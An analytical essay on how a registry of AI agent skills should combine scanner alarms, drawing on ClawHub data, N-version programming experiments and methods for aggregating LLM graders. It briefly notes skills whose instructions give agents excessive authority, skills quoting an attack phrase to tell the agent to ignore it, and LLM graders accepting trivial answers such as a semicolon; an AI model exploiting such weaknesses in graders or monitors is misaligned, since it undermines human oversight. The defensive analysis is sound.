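VirusTotal checks a skill's files against known malware and the reputations of files and web addresses. These checks provide little evidence when the danger is an instruction that gives the agent too much authority. The static rules search code and text for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords, regardless of what the skill is for. SkillSpector combines rules with a language model to assess the skill's instructions and declared permissions, but it has no data on a file's reputation as malware. None of the three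 fully observes what happens when an agent runs the skill.

Koc and colleagues counted a scanner as raising an alarm if it classed a skill as suspicious or malicious. By that definition, at least one scanner raised an alarm for 35,600 skills, or 52.8%.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
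| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static rules only | 805 | 1.2% |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static rules | 118 | 0.2% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had an alarm from only one scanner. SkillSpector and the static rules overlapped the most of any pair, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.104. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners identify distinct risks, and that a registry relying on any one of them would miss everything that scanner misses. If they are right, the agreement rule would be a poor choice for ClawHub, since requiring all three scanners to agree would dismiss the alarms on nearly 99% of the flagged skills.

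### The overlap that chance would produce

Two scanners that flag skills for unrelated reasons will still flag some of the same ones by chance. The expected number is the product of their two flag rates and the number of skills. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 of the 67,453 skills and the static rules flagged 4,434, so we would expect 5,225 × 4,434 / 67,453, or about 343, shared flags by chance.

| Scanners | Shared flags observed | Expected by chance | Ratio |
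|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 343 | 1.7 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 1.3 |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 1.6 |
| All three | 468 | 167 | 2.8 |

The scanners flag the same skills more often than chance predicts, and all three flag the same skill nearly three times as often as chance predicts. If they had flagged skills independently at the same rates, 87.5% of the flagged skills would have had only one alarm, but only 81.9% did. A large share of lone alarms is therefore weak evidence that scanners specialize, because scanners that flagged skills at random would produce an even larger share.

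SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills and raised 91% of the lone alarms. The other two scanners flagged too few skills to have confirmed most of those alarms.

VirusTotal and the static rules provide better evidence of specialization. They flag similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped heavily, but VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the static rules flagged. That is still higher than its rate of 7.7% across all skills, and the reason is unclear. Both may respond to real harm, or both may react to harmless features that some skills share, such as long scripts.

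### Suspicious and malicious verdicts

Koc and colleagues also compared the alarms with the verdicts of ClawHub's LLM grader, and here the scanners' roles appear to reverse.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
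| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious ones. Skills that SkillSpector did not flag were about 13 times as likely to have a malicious verdict as skills it flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each scanner inspects, since malware is usually in bundled code and SkillSpector mainly checks instructions and permissions.

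That explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for SkillSpector flagging malicious skills less often than clean ones. Missing results may be part of the reason, because Koc and colleagues count a failed or missing scan as no alarm, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. Those 1,247 could include many of the 192 malicious skills it did not flag. The published tables do not separate the skills it examined and passed from those it never assessed.

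Taking the verdicts as reference labels for the moment, the any-alarm rule performs very differently depending on what counts as harmful. For malicious skills, it adds almost nothing to VirusTotal:

| Alarms that count | Skills flagged | Malicious skills among them |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 |
| VirusTotal or static rules | 9,073 | 154 |
| Any of the three | 35,600 | 156 |

Including SkillSpector's alarms flags another 26,527 skills and catches two more malicious ones. No rule based on these alarms could catch the remaining 50, because no scanner flagged them. But if a suspicious verdict also counts as a catch, about 14,360 of the extra flags are correct, a precision of 54%, and no other scanner flagged those skills.

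ClawHub's "suspicious" label means that users should review a skill before trusting it, and many suspicious skills are not malicious. For example, the grader marked a Roku television controller published by a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because it did not adequately disclose that Telegram messages could also control the device. SkillSpector raises alarms even more broadly. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that uses the login session of a user's desktop app to copy their meeting notes to local files. The skill describes this openly, and the grader cleared it. Users can learn from these alarms what access a skill would have, which can be useful even when it is not a reason to block the skill.

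### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

ClawHub originally relied on VirusTotal's results to decide how to handle each skill. Under the process OpenClaw announced in February 2026, ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious.

By the May snapshot, an LLM grader was making the decision, and for 99.6% of the skills that grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It received the scanners' results along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. According to the ClawScan guide, it can also inspect the skill's files before it writes a verdict.

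The grader's verdicts depended on more than the number of alarms. It cleared 35% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, 31% of those that the static rules flagged and 41% of those that SkillSpector flagged. It also classed as suspicious or malicious 5,383 skills that no scanner had flagged. One skill that it classed as malicious openly advertised ways to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Such a tool can harm websites without being malware for the person who installs it.

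ClawHub applied some fixed rules alongside the grader. According to a May 2026 copy of its *Security + Moderation*, a malicious result from the static scanner was enough on its own to block an upload and hide all of the publisher's skills. Antivirus detections needed corroboration before they could put a skill behind the "suspicious" filter. ClawHub thus applied the any-alarm rule to an alarm it trusted and a stricter rule to others. By July, OpenClaw said that the static results were background for the grader and could not block installation.

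The grader's inputs have since changed. In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed VirusTotal and a new scanner, Tencent's A.I.G, which looks for vulnerable patterns in a skill's instructions. By late November, it no longer mentioned VirusTotal among the grader's inputs. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner that flagged 73% of the malicious skills in the May data.

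Under the November rules, neither a scary-looking capability nor an A.I.G finding is enough to block a skill. The grader checks whether the capability is disclosed, fits the skill's purpose and is supported by its stated use. The one exception is compiled Python files. A.I.G cannot inspect them, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent supplies a fix. This is stricter than acting on any alarm, because it blocks skills even when no detector has raised one.

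### Are lone alarms catches or mistakes?

The ClawHub data cannot settle this, because GPT-5.5 saw the alarms when it assigned the reference labels. If it tended to call a skill malicious because VirusTotal did, VirusTotal's 73% partly measures the influence of its alarms on the labels. If GPT-5.5 wrongly dismissed some of SkillSpector's alarms, the data would count correct detections as false positives.

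Koc and colleagues recognize this problem for SkillSpector. It and the grader both use language models, so they may agree because they judge in similar ways. The researchers reply that they are studying disagreement between scanners, which does not depend on the verdicts. That is true of the overlap counts, but those counts do not show which scanner was right, and the any-alarm rule is useful only if enough of the lone alarms are correct. OpenClaw nevertheless cites the study, which measured agreement between scanners and did not test accuracy, as evidence that several scanners and a grader work better than any single scanner.

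The verdicts may also miss malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

To find out how often lone alarms are correct, people would need to label a sample of the flagged items without seeing the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues suggest adding human labels for a sample that includes many skills with a single alarm. Their snapshot already contains some skills that people have confirmed as malicious, but the first release does not include those labels.

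A small check at the company Workloft gives some idea of how many false alarms could arise. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings that it rated high or critical. None was malicious, and 269 were false positives. Some of these came from skills that quoted a common attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. SkillSpector also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they had planted. Most of the collection was software the company already used or could install from a plugin catalogue, so malicious skills were probably rarer there than among new uploads to a public registry.

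Adding more scanners might not help. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested VirusTotal and several other detectors on software tools for AI agents and found high miss rates and high false positive rates.

### Which alarms to act on

If ClawHub had acted on every alarm in the May data, it would have flagged 37% of the skills that its own grader cleared. At a minute each, reviewing all 35,600 flagged skills would take nearly 600 hours. Acting only on alarms from VirusTotal and the static rules would reduce this to about 150 hours, but ClawHub would no longer flag two malicious skills and about 14,360 suspicious ones.

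The registry could also act on only some kinds of SkillSpector alarm. SkillSpector flagged dangerous code execution in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones. The difference was much smaller for possible data theft, which it flagged in 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones, because many legitimate skills send data elsewhere. Like the others, these comparisons are weakened because the grader saw the findings before deciding.

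How much evidence a registry needs also depends on what it does with an alarm. A warning harms a publisher less than a block does, but if ClawHub warned about every flagged skill, more than half of its catalogue would carry a warning. Koc and colleagues cite research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from such tools. A temporary hold protects users better than a warning and is easier to justify on a single alarm than a permanent ban. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive. Someone still has to review the held skills, so ClawHub could hold the few hundred a week that a small team might manage, but not everything SkillSpector flags.

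## The case that shared error causes make votes redundant

Both of the previous rules depend on the second detector adding information the first lacks. If both detectors misclassify the same items, the second vote mostly repeats the first.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To guard against bugs in critical systems, some manufacturers used N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the outputs are compared while the programs run. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps this way. Supporters of the method hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Separate teams also write detectors for the same job, so much of the theory carries over.

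### Why separate detectors fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can be expected to fail together even if the people who write them have no contact. In its model, some inputs are harder than others. When the model is applied to screening, each harmless package x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of all the detectors people might build for the same registry that would wrongly flag x. A library of arithmetic functions might have a difficulty near zero, while a legitimate installer that downloads and runs other programs might have a high one.

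Now pick two of these detectors at random. On any one package their errors are independent, so both flag it with probability θ(x)². The rate over all harmless packages is the average of θ(x)², and by the definition of variance:

joint error rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction if errors were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every package is equally hard. It has the same role as the covariance c0 in the earlier formulas. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

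The effect is much larger when errors are rare and a few packages cause most of them. Suppose that 10% of harmless packages are hard:

| Harmless packages | Share | One detector flags | Both detectors flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| Hard | 10% | 18.2% | 3.31% |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 0.33% |

Each detector has the 2% false positive rate of the earlier example, but both flag the same harmless package 0.33% of the time instead of 0.04%. Among 99,900 harmless uploads, the agreement rule would raise 331 false alarms instead of 40. When the first detector wrongly flags a package, the package has a 91% chance of being a hard one, so the second detector also flags it about 17% of the time.

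The error correlation (phi) here is only 0.15. To reach 0.4, the errors would have to be more concentrated, as they would be if, for example, about 5% of harmless packages each had a 41% chance of triggering a detector and the rest had no chance.

Shared causes of error weaken voting even when programs rarely fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would lower that rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in the model it falls by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs in the model, compared with five if failures were independent.

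### When different packages are hard for different detectors

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They allowed for programs developed by different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. With difficulties θA and θB, the formula becomes:

joint error rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

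Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. Suppose each detector still has a hard tenth of harmless packages, but not necessarily the same tenth:

| Share of A's hard packages that are also hard for B | Both detectors flag | False alarms among 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008% | 8 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 40 |
| 50% | 0.17% | 169 |
| All | 0.33% | 331 |

If the overlap is 10%, as chance would produce, the joint rate is the same as under independence. With no overlap, it is about a fifth of that.

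A registry should not count on a negative correlation between the misses of different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found one positive and one negative, but the negative case was rather contrived. Partial overlap in what the methods miss is a more realistic goal, and it still helps. If the methods are equally good, the best any-alarm panel uses all of them and spreads the detectors as evenly as possible. For example, two detectors using method A, two using B and one using C would miss less than three using A and one each using B and C. For majority votes, Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can make detection worse.

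The second detector also has to be accurate enough. If its errors were independent of the first one's but it flagged 20% of harmless packages, both detectors would flag 0.4% of them. Two similar detectors that are error-prone on the same tenth of harmless packages would do better, with both flagging 0.33%.

These formulas give averages over detectors that people might build, and a particular pair can do better or worse than the average. A registry also cannot estimate how difficult each package is without running many separately built detectors on it. The models explain why errors coincide, but the registry still has to measure how often its own detectors err on the same packages.

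### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of the same program, which reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

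Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

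Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures for that pair would be less than one. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar, as the difficulty model would suggest.

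Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers because computers store numbers with limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Other programs failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated. For a registry, comparing how two detectors work is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their errors.

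The votes were far from redundant. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, a majority vote among three programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over all possible groups of three, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would fail on about one input in a million. Voting would therefore remove about 95% of failures, though some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

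### The dispute, and a repeat with AI agents

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected the experiment, arguing that a class project with a six-page specification was too small to test the method and that the programs had not been tested enough. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Before acceptance, the researchers removed 82 faults and found only one identical pair.

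In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also noted that the group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. By then, a team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent, in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities.

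Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence, but they claimed little more than that. They wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

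Joint failures were rarer than in 1986, but voting removed only two-thirds of failures instead of 95%. The difference must come from how many programs failed at once. When programs failed together on an input, an average of about 30% of the possible groups of three would have failed, compared with about 3% in the 1986 data. A registry should therefore record how many of its detectors share each error, as well as how often errors coincide. The choice of programs mattered too, since 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

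Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also lists ambiguity among the causes of the 1986 failures, but Knight and Leveson themselves thought none of the common faults came from it. Whether errors come from ambiguity or difficulty matters to a registry, which can clarify a vague definition of "suspicious" but has less control over how hard a package is to judge.

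### What Condorcet's theorem needs

The hope that larger panels are more reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the members err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

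The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real groups fall short of this. Even jurors who never talk to one another hear the same witnesses and share concepts and methods. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will be wrong together. Independence is more plausible if we consider only cases where the evidence is the same. But where that evidence is misleading, each juror is probably wrong more than half the time, which violates the theorem's other condition.

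Items that fool more than half of all possible detectors have the same effect on a registry's panel. Suppose that, of the example's 100 harmful uploads, 90 are easy and each detector misses them 4% of the time, while ten are hard and each detector misses them 64% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10%:

| Majority vote among | Harmful uploads caught |
|---|---|
| 1 detector | 90 |
| 3 detectors | 92.5 |
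| 3 detectors, if errors were independent | 97.2 |
| A very large panel | 90 |

The very large panel catches every easy upload and misses every hard one, so it does no better than one detector. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises when more are added.

The any-alarm rule avoids this problem because each added detector has another 36% chance of catching a hard upload. Ten detectors would miss about 1% of the hard uploads, but false alarms would also increase with each detector added.

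### How many votes a panel is worth

The earlier formula for effective votes follows from how averages behave. If n detectors have the same error rate and every pair has an error correlation of phi, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)·phi)/n times that of one detector. For m independent detectors, the factor is 1/m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·phi)

As n grows, m approaches a ceiling of 1/phi:

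| Error correlation | 2 detectors | 3 detectors | 10 detectors | 64 detectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, three detectors are worth two-thirds as many votes as an unlimited panel, and going from ten detectors to 64 adds only about a quarter of a vote. Kohli's nine LLM graders, for example, were worth about 2.2 votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for sources that estimate a quantity and called them "remarkably low".

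By this measure, most votes in a large correlated panel are redundant, but a few effective votes can still greatly reduce misses. The ten antivirus engines in the CloudAV study amounted to only about 2.7 effective votes on recent malware, but acting on any alarm lowered the miss rate from 26% to 3%.

The measure can also make a panel look better than it is. The two detectors in the first table above produced eight times as many joint false alarms as independence predicts. Their correlation is only 0.15, so the measure still counts them as 1.7 votes.

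The formula also assumes that all pairs have roughly the same correlation. Suppose a registry runs six equally accurate detectors, but five always give the same verdict and the sixth errs independently. The average correlation is 0.67, so the formula gives 1.4 votes. But the five copies always win a majority vote, so the panel is worth one vote. If the registry treated the copies as a single detector, it would have two independent votes.

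To check the assumption, Kohli also divides the number of graders by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is large when much of the panel errs together. The two methods agreed closely for the nine graders. For the six detectors here, the second method gives 1.2 votes, so it also doesn't show that the registry could have two votes.

### What detectors have in common

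In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply both difficulty models to computer security. They warn that any remaining influence common to two defences, even receiving the same inputs, will tend to make them fail together. Package and skill detectors share several such influences.

Detectors often lack the same context. Those that read only the uploaded files cannot determine who controls a server that the code contacts, or whether users expect the code to send their data there. Each has to guess from the same clues, so adding another such detector gives the registry no new evidence.

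Shared training data and labels are another cause of shared errors. Detectors trained on the same malware collection can learn the same mistakes, including wrong labels like those Guo and colleagues found in existing npm collections. LLM graders from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Testing can add to the problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make programs individually more reliable but less diverse. Similarly, if a registry tunes all its detectors on one set of known malware, they could make fewer misses overall but have a larger share of those misses in common.

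Detectors built in different ways can still rely on the same features, such as installation scripts. A rule set may flag packages with these scripts because its author thought the scripts were risky, and a classifier may flag them because such scripts were common in its malware samples. A detector that uses different evidence, such as what a package does when it runs, is more likely to clear the legitimate packages.

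Some harmless code is hard to clear because it uses the same functions as malware. A password-recovery tool has to read stored passwords, and an installer may have to download and run other programs. These packages resemble the hard tenth in the example. If a registry gives its detectors different evidence, training data and features, their hard packages should overlap less, but code like this will probably remain harder than average for most of them.

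Littlewood and Strigini describe making each layer of a defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the other layers. A registry could likewise test candidates for its second detector on the first detector's errors and choose the one that does best, even if another is more accurate overall. These tests can only use samples the registry already has. Those samples may understate how often both detectors will miss the same upload, because publishers who can test uploads against the detectors will favour ones that both miss.

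## The case for weighting detectors by how their errors overlap

A registry that knows how often its detectors err together can still learn something from a second alarm, as long as it counts that alarm for less. In the earlier example, each detector has a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%. The two verdicts multiply the odds that an upload is harmful by these factors:

| Detectors raising an alarm | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
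|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| One | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Both | 2,025 | 103 |

A lone alarm is equally strong evidence of harm in both columns. But correlation makes two alarms about 20 times weaker as evidence of harm, and makes two passes less reassuring. With two detectors, weights add little to the simple rules because there are only four possible combinations of verdicts. Weights can add more with ten detectors, which have 1,024 possible combinations, but the right weights are hard to find.

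### Estimating error rates without labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, and Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, apply the method to anaesthetists who rated the same patients. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for language models that label the same items with different biases. For a registry, it would work like this:

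1. Guess whether each item is harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as reference labels and calculate the base rate and each detector's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful. Start with the base-rate odds. For each detector that flagged the item, multiply by recall divided by the false positive rate. For each that passed it, multiply by the miss rate divided by one minus the false positive rate.
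4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because detectors with independent errors agree more often than chance predicts only if they all respond to harm. If p is the base rate and J is a detector's recall minus its false positive rate, the covariance between the verdicts of two such detectors, A and B, is p(1 − p)·J_A·J_B. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that three such detectors are enough to recover every error rate, provided each does better than chance. Two detectors are too few because their verdicts provide only three numbers from which to estimate five unknowns.

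Rare errors cause problems even when they are independent. Pullin and colleagues note that the standard procedure often estimates a probability as exactly 0 or 1. If it estimates a detector's false positive rate as 0, a single alarm from that detector is enough to classify a package or skill as malicious, whatever the other detectors report.

### How a correlated group gains too much weight

The covariance formula also explains what goes wrong when detectors share errors. Solving it for detector A gives:

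J_A² = cov(A,B) · cov(A,C) / [p(1 − p) · cov(B,C)]

If detectors A and B make the same mistakes, cov(A,B) rises. A and B then look more accurate because cov(A,B) is in the numerator of their accuracy estimates, while C looks less accurate because cov(A,B) is in the denominator of its estimate.

Suppose half the items are harmful and all three detectors have false positive and miss rates of 10%. C errs independently of the other two. With enough items, the method gives these estimates:

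| | True error rate | Estimate if A and B have an error correlation of 0.4 | Estimate if A and B are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 5.7% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 13.9% | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.4, when A and B flag an item and C passes it, the true odds of harm are about 2 to 1, but the method estimates them at 44 to 1. Its estimates also exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of verdicts, so checking them against the data would not reveal the mistake.

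A fourth detector makes it possible to test whether errors are independent. If they all are, cov(A,B)·cov(C,D) equals cov(A,D)·cov(C,B). In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) look for pairs of classifiers that break this pattern, sort them into groups, and model each group as several noisy copies of one hidden source. They developed the method partly for a DNA mutation detection contest with more than 100 classifiers. It is poorly suited to a registry with three scanners because its guarantee provides no assurance when there are only three groups.

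### Adding terms for pairs of graders

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, work at Amazon and model the overlap directly. Ising models come from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Here, let V_j be 1 if grader j flags an item and 0 if not. Within each class, harmful or harmless, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

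exp( Σ h_j·V_j + Σ W_jk·V_j·V_k )

The first sum runs over graders, and h_j is grader j's own tendency to flag. The second runs over pairs. The coupling W_jk is positive if graders j and k flag together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the item is harmful:

b + Σ a_j·V_j + Σ b_jk·V_j·V_k

Each b_jk is the pair's coupling among harmful items minus its coupling among harmless ones. If the couplings are the same in both classes, every b_jk is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote, though its weights differ from those that would be best if the graders were independent. If the couplings differ, the best rule is quadratic in the votes, so how much one grader's alarm counts depends on which other graders have raised one.

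The two detectors in the running example need the quadratic rule because their coupling differs between harmless and harmful items. For a pair, the coupling is the logarithm of the odds ratio, and that ratio was about 58 among harmless items and 13 among harmful ones. The pair term is therefore negative, which is why, in the table at the start of this section, the first alarm raises the odds almost a hundredfold and the second only about 22-fold.

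Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that assumes graders vote independently can remain worse than the best rule no matter how many graders vote. In their first theorem, every grader flags half the items in each class, so no single vote is informative. But on any given item, the graders nearly all vote the same way if it belongs to one class and split if it belongs to the other. The votes therefore provide no information under the independence-based rule, while a rule based on how lopsided the votes are makes almost no errors when the panel is large.

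In the second theorem, each grader is better than chance. Most harmful items draw a large majority of flags, but a fixed share draws a large majority of passes, and the independence-based rule always misses that share. The better rule recognises these items because harmless ones never draw as many passes. In practice, a registry would probably not block a package because too many detectors passed it. The theorem shows that such a gap between the two rules can exist, but LLM graders may never behave this way.

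The example with three graders is also rather artificial, because two of the three are wrong most of the time. The independence-based rule uses the correct individual error rates but still gives a 97% probability to a class whose true probability is 4%.

The experiments are more persuasive. Ten language models judged whether passages answered questions, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were accurate. All the methods learned from the votes alone:

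| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings in both classes | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the gain came from the simpler Ising model, whose best rule is still a weighted vote. Using separate couplings for each class added about one point on two tasks and nothing on summaries, even though the estimated couplings were almost four times as strong for good summaries as for bad ones. The summary task had only 1,000 training items, and with ten graders there are 45 couplings to estimate in each class.

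Kohli is much less hopeful about reweighting because stable methods closed at most 11% of one panel's shortfall. On one dataset, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, while a plain majority vote scored 72.0%. Weights based on error correlations helped on another dataset but did worse than majority vote on a third. Kohli did not test Ising models, so the two results can both be right.

### A hidden common influence

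Graders may also err together because something other than quality, such as the length of an answer, sways all of them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each grader's score as a mixture of true quality and such hidden influences. It uses the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix to separate direct links between a few graders from factors that affect many. It then assumes the strongest common factor is quality and weights the graders by how closely their scores follow it. A second version, which can handle yes-or-no labels, sorts the graders into three roughly independent groups and uses three-way patterns in their scores.

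CARE's largest reported gain is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority vote, on a dataset of rated chatbot answers. Averaging the scores achieved much of that gain, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than that of averaging. On six classification and preference datasets, CARE's second version beat majority vote every time and beat all the older methods on five. The first version did worse than majority vote on three, so a user would need to know which version to choose. The Dawid–Skene method beat majority vote on three of the same datasets and lost on the other three, twice by 15 points.

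CARE also resisted some simple tricks. When an answer was only a semicolon, a majority of graders accepted it as correct 44% of the time, while CARE never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", CARE still accepted it 37% of the time, compared with 56% for the majority.

### Fourteen lenient graders

Graders can also share a bias toward one verdict, and correcting it may matter more than modelling how the errors of each pair overlap. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the feedback. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

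The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They compared the estimates with human labels for six of the models:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Reject if at least four of 14 object | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

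Much of majority vote's error came from missing verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total. After repairs, the rule of four objections still did better than majority vote.

A low threshold makes sense because a lenient grader's objection is strong evidence and its approval is weak evidence. If a grader objects to 25% of invalid items and 4% of valid ones, an objection multiplies the odds that an item is invalid by 6.25, but an approval divides them by only 1.28. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so if the graders' errors were independent, three objections from 14 graders would make an item more likely invalid than valid. Correlated errors would raise the number of objections needed.

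So when graders share a bias toward one verdict, a panel should need more votes to reach that verdict. Cisco's skill scanner is biased the other way, toward flagging. In the test results given earlier, its alarm multiplies the odds of harm by only 1.7, while a pass divides them by about 5. A panel of such scanners should therefore need more than a bare majority to flag a skill.

A rule can estimate the share of invalid feedback well and still misjudge many individual items. The four-objection rule caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of valid feedback. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 65, but only 23 of those would be invalid. About 26% of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 graders, so no threshold or set of weights can recover them.

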